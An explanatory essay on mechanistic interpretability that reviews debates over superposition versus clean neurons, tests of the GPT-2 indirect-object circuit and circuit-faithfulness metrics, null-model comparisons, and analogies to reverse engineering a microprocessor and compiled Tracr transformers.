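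Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B would find the same features if only the random starting weights changed. Autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only about 30% of them. If the network has one true list of features, the method does not recover it reliably. Features also proved less precise than their names. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection at all.

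Other researchers applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. The usual summary scores for interpretability often failed to distinguish the features they found from those of trained networks. One possible reason is that the text itself consists of many rarely active features, and a random network largely preserves this structure. A feature with a clear name may therefore reflect the data rather than anything the network learned to compute. Some features in trained networks clearly came from learned computation, so the result is mainly a reason to be cautious about the scores.

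None of this refutes superposition, because a poor method for separating features would fail these tests even if the features were there. But by 2025 the field's hypothesis rested on a toy model and a few examples, and the output of its method did not depend much on whether the hypothesis was true.

Meanwhile, some researchers had gone back to neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes how Arora and colleagues built circuits for subject–verb agreement from neurons, and these were about as small and faithful as circuits built from autoencoder features. Around 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour. Their work came from the research lab Transluce and appeared in November 2025, nearly a year before Cammarata's essay.

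### From cats and cars to a V shape

Cammarata looked again at the images that most activate the InceptionV1 neuron, searching for one thing they might all show. He decided it was a V shape, like the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it. These examples are better evidence for the V shape than the original images because they involve neither cats nor cars.

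Other examples are harder to judge. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* says the neuron responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's. A dobermann has a long, wedge-shaped head, so someone who knew only the description "V shape" might well have expected a response. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This is a more modest claim than saying it detects V shapes instead of cats and cars.

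Cammarata also withdrew the circuit. The car detector does connect to the dog neurons, but superposition requires a later neuron to read "car" back out of their combination, and he now says none does. This was the only such circuit he and his colleagues had shown, and he knows of no other published example.

In place of superposition, he proposes *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron learns to detect one thing, then extends to related things, and from those to others. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last responses look unrelated in the finished neuron, but following it through training shows how one grew out of the other. The idea comes from a subsection of a 2021 paper he co-authored, which he says the field forgot.

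His main experiment concerns InceptionV1's last layer, where almost no neurons had been easy to interpret. He retrained the model with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The versions with fewer neurons used broader concepts instead of mixing unrelated things. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

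This experiment tests the hypothesis more directly than reinterpreting one neuron does, because superposition predicts more mixing of unrelated concepts in smaller networks. It also gives an ordinary explanation for the original network's messy neurons, which is that the late layers had learned badly. But someone still has to judge whether a neuron in a small network represents a broad concept or an arbitrary mixture, and the cat-and-car neuron shows that an expert can easily change his mind about that.

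A language model with clean neurons could still have superposition in its residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. If most of these neurons have their own concept, the stream has to carry far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions must overlap. Cammarata's argument is only about whether neurons hold unrelated things, so the pentagon could still be a reasonable picture of how neurons share the stream.

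### Comparing 1.7% with 90%

Much of the excitement about the essay came from its figures for language models. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used the language model GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL. By its most generous measure, it had interpreted about 1.7% of them. The newer estimates are much higher:

| | 2023 | 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
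| What the researchers counted | All 307,200 neurons | A random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles in preliminary audits |
| Standard | A written explanation predicts the neuron's activations well | The neuron has one main meaning | The pole has one main job |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

Cammarata adds that about 7% of poles in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

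The old and new figures use different standards. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron and then used it to predict the neuron's activations on text. The researchers scored these predictions against the real activations, and the 1.7% are the neurons that scored above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A neuron with one clear meaning could still fail if GPT-4 described it badly or could not predict how strongly it would respond, and a neuron with two unrelated meanings could pass if the explanation listed both.

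Another difference is that the figure for Qwen3-32B counts poles rather than neurons. Neurons in many recent models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each direction is called a pole. A neuron that responds to one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative has two jobs, but counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, and in many of those the two jobs could differ.

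The GPT-2 XL comparison at least uses the same model. The sample of 500 is large enough that random sampling error is only about four percentage points either side of 70%. The larger uncertainty is about what counts as one meaning. Cammarata says the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and how closely related two uses have to be. His neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to the technology of the period. He thinks no single score matters much, and included one because early readers wanted a rough number. The blogger thezvi, who admired the essay, also warned in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like.

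Some of the difference does come from better tools. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the software analyzed only earlier words, while the neuron was often predicting that "boat" would come next. Another neuron responded to the letters "pr" and to apparently random strings in web addresses, which turned out to contain words with "pr" once decoded. This case is convincing because decoding follows fixed rules and leaves little room for interpretation, less than a label like "V shape" does.

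### What other researchers made of it

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his objection that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that partly understanding what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might take part in a harmful plan when it is active alongside one for socks.

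*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports two other sceptical views. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, was also unmoved. In a post that thezvi quotes, Gao and others in the field call the work "fine".

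Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true. A researcher can know the main function of each neuron without understanding the network as a whole, just as someone can know what each word in a language means without knowing what is in a particular book.

Goodfire published its technical evidence on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced how each neuron connects to others and found that most have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest.

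Their strongest evidence comes from AI agents that ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. This task is easy, however, because the comparison passages were random text. If a neuron responds to Colorado, even a rough description is enough to tell its passages from random ones. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

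Tigges and colleagues are more cautious than the essay's title suggests. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and claim that a neuron's important activations have a few roles that can be described briefly. A neuron with two unrelated roles would fit this claim, so their results support studying neurons directly but don't show that superposition is wrong.

Later in November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first test on 23 open models. The test measured how many neurons each model has to keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families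 of ordinary, single-network models tested.

In larger models, individual neurons may therefore be easier to understand, but each prediction may involve more of them. This supports Nanda's worry about combinations. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's test left out one expert, which processes every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, compared with the reported 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models assign tokens to experts. inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used.

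In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons write as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that responds both to a password-cracking tool and to one of the Gospels. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, so both inputs call for the word "John". An automatic description of the inputs did not mention John, so it missed the neuron's role, as descriptions based on causes alone did with the two absolute-value networks. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

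The John neuron does not fit neatly into either explanation. Its inputs look unrelated to anyone studying what activates the neuron, but the grouping is not arbitrary, because they share one thing, the word they should lead to. Some neurons that researchers once offered as examples of superposition may be of this kind.

Shone and Dunlap's second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A similar result counted against sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind. Neurons have the advantage that nobody has to train a second network to find them.

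There is also evidence that the two methods partly agree. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn to imitate an MLP layer using a few active features. Many of these features matched single neurons in both inputs and effect. The others varied between training runs, which might suggest that they are artefacts, but many represented interpretable concepts that the neurons did not, so discarding them could lose something real.

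All of this work describes how neurons behave on particular collections of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate what models would do in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

### Predictions that separate the two hypotheses

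Retraining the same network from different random starting weights would test whether its neurons group things arbitrarily. Under superposition, cats might share a neuron with cars in one network and with bridges in another, as long as cats rarely appear with either. If neurons group things because they are alike, the same unexpected pairs should recur across networks. A computer could count the pairs without anyone having to decide what a neuron means.

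Checkpoints offer another test. Recursive generalisation predicts that a neuron's second response begins close to its first, as "diy" did to "iy", whereas superposition allows it to appear anywhere that causes little interference. A researcher could examine a neuron in an early checkpoint, write down which responses are likely to grow out of its first, then check whether the fully trained neuron has them.

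The V shape needs a blind test, because people are good at finding something in common between any two things when they look for it. One could make false neurons by mixing the top images of two randomly chosen real ones, and shuffle them among real neurons that seem polysemantic. For each neuron, a rater would see half of the images and describe what they have in common, without listing categories such as "cats or cars". A second rater would use only this description to pick out the other half from a set of similar images. Under superposition, the descriptions should work about as badly for the real neurons as for the false ones. They should work clearly better for the real neurons if cats and cars share a neuron because of their shape.

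The tests by Tigges and colleagues are blind in one respect, because the judge model sees only a description. But the description may list several roles, so the tests measure whether people can describe a neuron, not whether it has a single meaning. On 28 November, inneratom-ai announced that they were preparing a labelling study of the 90% figure. Unless that study mixes false neurons in with the real ones, a high score could mean either that neurons have single meanings or that the labellers are good at inventing meanings.

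## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: what it takes to test a claimed circuit

Knowing what individual neurons respond to doesn't explain how the parts of a network work together. A claimed circuit offers an explanation for one task by naming the parts involved, their connections and what each part contributes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. This became the most studied circuit in any language model, and later tests of it exposed problems with how researchers judge circuits in general.

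### Finding the other name

A model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. They measured GPT-2's *lead*, which is how much higher it scored the right name than the wrong one. The average lead was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. GPT-2 scored the right name higher in 99.3% of sentences.

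They proposed that GPT-2 works by elimination. It finds the names, drops any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Their circuit uses 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Attends | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | from "went" to the first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | from the second "John" to the first | record where the first "John" was |
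| Induction heads | from the second "John" to "went" | supply the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | from the last word to the second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | from the last word to "Mary" | raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | from the last word to "Mary" | lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | varies | raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

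The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with *path patching*, a narrower form of activation patching. Path patching replaces a head's activation with one from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct connections from that head to a chosen target. When the target was the final scores, three heads, the name movers, had a large positive effect. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

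They then targeted the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. These heads could be passing on the name "John" or its position. When the researchers changed only the position information coming from the duplicate-token and induction heads, the lead fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect. So the duplicate-token and induction heads mostly pass on a pointer to the first "John". Induction heads had a different role in the earlier studies, where they predicted the next token.

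The account covers only attention heads. GPT-2 could still do the task after losing any single MLP layer except the first, but not after losing all the later ones together. Wang and colleagues did not work out what those layers contribute.

### Heads that take over after an ablation

When the researchers removed all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had compensated, and the researchers called these backup name movers. Four of them had already behaved much like name movers, while the other four had been doing various other things. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

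*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this *self-repair* to the two negative name movers rather than to backup heads. The negative heads lower the score of a name that earlier heads have already made likely, so they lower it less when the name movers are removed. If the name movers add 3 to the lead and the negative heads subtract 1, the lead is 2. Removing the name movers would reduce it to −1 if the negative heads still subtracted 1, but only to 0 if they then subtracted nothing.

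In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from models of several families and sizes, ran the models on ordinary text, and found self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot. Part of it came from the last normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before the model produces its scores.

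As with the spare induction heads, a small effect after an ablation does not show that a head is unimportant. A large effect can also mislead. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing properly as soon as researchers silence a certain brain region but recover their song after permanent damage to that region. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so its effect overstates what the silenced region does.

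### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps information that all the sentences share, such as their grammar, and removes information about which name occurs twice.

- *Faithfulness*: the circuit should have about the same lead as the full model. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's lead.
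- *Completeness*: the circuit and the model should still have similar leads after losing the same heads, whichever heads those are.
- *Minimality*: every head in the circuit should matter, at least once certain other heads are gone.

The completeness test is meant to detect redundancy. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful. But a researcher who knows about only one circuit will expect the model to fail when that circuit is removed, and the model will still work by using the other.

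The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and found small gaps. They then searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time, and found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's lead. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the lead by only about 1%.

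The researchers also tested a simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have preferred it. But it did worse when the researchers removed whole classes or random sets of heads, which showed that it was less complete.

### Swapping what should be interchangeable

*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests whether an explanation leaves out anything that matters. If an explanation includes only some of the information in an activation, researchers should be able to replace that activation with one from another input that shares the same information, without lowering the model's performance. For example, if a head passes on only the position of the first "John", its output from a sentence about Anna and Tom should work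 equally well, as long as the repeated name first appears in the same place. If performance falls, the explanation is missing something.

The full test makes such swaps separately along every path from the input to the output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through any of 12 heads or skip the layer, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths before counting the MLP layers. An explanation can also pass by claiming very little. If it says that every detail of every activation matters, it allows no swaps, so the test cannot show that it is wrong.

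### A score that depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues asked how much the 87% depends on the way researchers run the circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. The studies differed in whether they ablated whole heads or only the connections between them, what they replaced the original activations with, and whether they treated each position in the text separately.

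They then varied these choices for the indirect-object circuit. Ablating connections instead of heads gave much higher scores. Scores fell when they ablated at every position, rather than only outside those the circuit specifies, and when they used activations from a single other sentence instead of an average. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median well above 100%, so the circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

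The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating percentages. For example, if the full model has leads of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts and the circuit has leads of 3 and 1, averaging the leads first gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. The original study averaged the leads first, which also gives the lower score on the real data. A few individual prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Although the circuit matched the model on average, it did not match it on many individual prompts.

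Some of this disagreement is about what the task is. GPT-2 has to predict that a name comes next and choose which one. Setting activations outside the circuit to zero destroys the information for both steps, so the circuit has to do both. Replacing those activations with averages from similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Both tests are reasonable, but they call for different circuits, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

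### Tests that a circuit can fail

A score of 87% also doesn't say what would count as failure. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote three strict statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the model as the other way round. They allowed a tolerance of ten percentage points either side of 50%.
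- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to how well the full model does.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out what an irrelevant connection does, they added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new connections, 10,000 times for the indirect-object circuit.

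They applied these tests to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models and to two from programs compiled directly into a transformer's weights, where the correct circuit is known. The greater-than circuit completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

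| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |

The induction and docstring circuits, which did better, came from very small transformers. The failures on minimality are the easiest to interpret, because Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

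The other two tests are harder to interpret. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outperforms the model, but not by how much. A circuit that did slightly better on every prompt would fail, while one that did much better on half the prompts and much worse on the rest would pass. The independence test has no tolerance, so with enough data a circuit would fail if even a trace of the task remained elsewhere in the model. Passing either test means only that the researchers detected no problem, and they did not study how often the tests miss one.

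The circuit did much better in comparisons with random circuits. It was more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. But when the researchers replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the whole model. This didn't happen when they replaced activations with zeros, so the size of the damage also depends on the ablation method. The circuit clearly includes something important to the task, but it is incomplete and contains unnecessary parts.

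### Thousands of explanations for one small network

More than one explanation might still pass better tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their first network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

A common way to explain such a network is to find a circuit that does the task and then interpret its units. The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations in which every unit acted as a logic gate and all the gates fitted together.

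The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for where the network carries it out. A network could compute XOR, for example, as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". A match is perfect if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network. The researchers tested just two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 versions altogether.

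Even a single unit can be interpreted in more than one way. If a unit adds its two inputs, its activation is 0 when both are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. It is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The rest of the circuit rules out some interpretations but usually leaves many.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, which suggests that networks trained on more tasks have fewer possible explanations. Nobody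 knows whether this helps in a language model, because nobody can list the candidate explanations there.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The scanner measures many places at once, so some will appear to respond by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

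*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other methods found plausible structure in networks with random weights. In the paper's own example, a probe used the activations of an untrained BERT model to predict, better than chance, whether film reviews were positive. This is possible because random weights still turn "awful" and "great" into different activations, which the probe can learn to tell apart.

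They propose treating an explanation as an estimate, like the estimated effect of a drug. A researcher first has to specify which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. For the indirect-object circuit, the questions could be how removing various heads changes the lead, the allowed explanations could be sets of connected heads, and the error could be the difference between the circuit's lead and the model's. The best explanation has the smallest average error. If several are equally good, the researcher cannot use the data to choose between them and should report that uncertainty instead of picking one.

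The proposal also needs a *null model*, which shows what the method would find if the mechanism were absent. The simplest one keeps the network's architecture and randomises its weights. The researcher applies the same method to many such networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. Méloux and colleagues ran this test on the film reviews with 20 random versions of BERT. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random versions. With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a layer would have to beat all of them to pass the usual 5% threshold. Correcting for tests on all 12 layers, as the salmon study recommends, would take at least 239 random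 networks. The trained model's lead over the random versions was larger in the later layers, so a larger experiment might well find a significant difference.

Beating random weights is a very weak test, as the paper says. Randomising GPT-2's weights destroys both the proposed mechanism and the model's ability to do the task. The comparison can therefore show that a finding depends on training, but not that the S-inhibition heads do what Wang and colleagues say. A better null model would keep the ability and change only the explanation. The random circuits that Shi and colleagues drew from the trained model come closer to this.

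### When several descriptions can all be right

Having several valid explanations need not be a defect. In the XOR paper, Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants to predict or control a network may not care whether an explanation is unique, as long as it works. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. The dead-salmon paper similarly holds that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose, but that which one is best for a given purpose is an objective matter.

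This is a good answer when the explanations agree about everything anyone wants to know. For example, whether to call a unit that adds its inputs an OR gate or an AND gate is partly a choice of words. But people often want an explanation they can apply to new cases, so the answer is poor when explanations fit the same data but give different predictions for new cases.

In the indirect-object task, the rules "drop the name that occurs twice" and "drop the subject of the last clause" give the same answer for every sentence in the original templates. They give different results if an extra sentence mentions Mary again before John gives her anything. Both names then occur twice, so the first rule drops both, while the second still leaves Mary. On prompts like this, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When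 the extra sentence repeated John instead of Mary, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length does not explain the errors.

The result favours the explanation based on repeated names. But the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one in 77% of these prompts, which neither rule alone explains. The researchers accept that they do not fully understand this, and that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

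### The same algorithm in different heads

Explanations can also differ in how long they stay true. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits in the Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. In the model with 160 million weights, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one after about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance on the task did not suffer.

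The researchers also tested whether the algorithm had changed too. They reverse engineered the circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps. For each step, they compared the effect of ablating the heads proposed to carry it out with the effect of ablating all the heads that could. They repeated this at earlier checkpoints, choosing the heads again each time. The proposed heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for over 70% in the last step, where name movers and similar heads produce the answer. These shares stayed stable after the circuit had formed, even as individual heads changed roles. They were also high in larger models, with up to 2.8 billion weights.

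Hu and colleagues argue from results like this that researchers should treat the choice of what to describe, whether neurons, heads or whole algorithms, as a hypothesis. Here, the description in terms of steps stayed accurate during training even though the heads carrying out those steps changed.

The selection of heads favored these steps, though, because at each checkpoint Tigges and colleagues kept only heads that already behaved in the expected way and helped with the task. This makes it harder to notice a different algorithm running alongside the expected one, although it does not guarantee that the selected heads will account for most of the effect. The study also covers only one family of models, and it examines the algorithm on only one simple task. Some details still varied between models. The model with 160 million weights did not use duplicate-token heads, although the larger ones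 did. Heads that lower the score of a likely name work against the right answer in GPT-2, but they helped in Pythia because they mostly lowered the score of the wrong name.

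## A microprocessor and compiled transformers: testing methods on systems already understood

When a circuit in GPT-2 fails a test, either the circuit or the test could be wrong, because nobody independently knows the right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by trying their methods on a system people already understand.

### Neuroscience on a games console

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the chip inside the Apple I. Other researchers had dissolved its casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. They then wrote a simulator accurate enough for Jonas and Kording to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording could record or alter any simulated transistor at any moment.

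Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The part that adds is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard analyses from neuroscience would lead to anything like this description.

They began with lesions, the equivalent of ablation. They forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped every game. For about 200 others it stopped two games, and for 186 it stopped only one. No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, even if forcing it on stops only that game. If *Donkey Kong* happened to be the only game that used a certain instruction before its first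 frame, the transistors for that instruction would look specific to *Donkey Kong*.

The other analyses also found structure:

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves, which compare how often a transistor switches on with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly prefer certain brightnesses | The five examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
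| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs are nearly unrelated, but the group does not behave as if its members were independent | Very simple interactions produce this pattern |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are side effects of the computation |
| Granger causality, which checks whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Several influences between regions | Some are real, but the analysis missed one in *Pitfall* and linked two independent parts in *Donkey Kong* |
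| Dimensionality reduction, which summarises all the transistors in six signals | Some signals follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both exist, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

The last result resembles a successful probe. The clock signal is real and easy to read from the transistors, but someone could know all about the clock without learning that the chip can add.

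### Looking for an adder

None of these analyses tested a hypothesis about how the chip works. Jonas and Kording agree that better theories would have helped, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for them.

A hypothesis would also have made the lesions more informative. An adder adds two binary numbers column by column, carrying to the next column when necessary. If a researcher disables all the carries, 4 + 1 should still give 5, because 100 + 001 needs no carry, but 3 + 1 should give 2, because 011 + 001 becomes 010. Finding exactly these errors would be strong evidence that the circuit is an adder, whereas the original experiment could show only that a game did not start. To run the better experiment, a researcher would have to choose the instructions that the chip executes, a kind of control that Jonas and Kording say their study lacked. They also warn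 that guessing and testing may never succeed if a system's structure is too complicated to guess.

Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, objects that they left out direct stimulation. A researcher who set the voltages on one transistor and measured the response would soon learn how it works, and could then move up to gates, adders and larger modules. Direct stimulation is easy in a neural network, where a researcher can set any activation, but it is hard to decide where one module ends and the next begins. Benster accepts that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, and nobody knows what a language model's are either.

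Benster also notes that a damaged chip tends to either crash or run normally, whereas brain damage often changes behaviour only slightly. GPT-2 is more like the brain here, since it still picked the right name almost as well without its name movers.

People designed the chip, while brains evolved and networks learn through training. This difference is the most obvious objection to generalising from the chip, and Jonas and Kording themselves advise caution about extending their results to brains, but it may also make the chip the easier case. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, argues that taking a system apart works only if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part. Engineers build modules this way on purpose, whereas the parts of an evolved system developed together and may have no clear boundaries. The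 same worry applies to neural networks, because training adjusts all of a network's weights together.

Even so, a method could fail on the chip because it depends on something brains have but chips lack. The study is therefore better evidence that people were too confident in these methods than that the methods are never useful.

### Transformers with a known answer

Interpretability researchers have built test systems much closer to the networks they study. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The program must be written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention and MLP layers.

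Tracr can compile a program that reports what fraction of the letters so far are x into a transformer. It gives each variable in the program its own dimensions in the residual stream. An MLP layer writes 1 in the dimension for "is x" wherever the letter is x, and 0 elsewhere. An attention head then attends equally to every position so far and averages these numbers. For the input x a x x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Anyone testing a method on this transformer already knows which head does the averaging and what information it needs.

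The two compiled circuits that passed all of Shi and colleagues' statistical tests came from programs like this. That result shows that a correct circuit can pass the tests.

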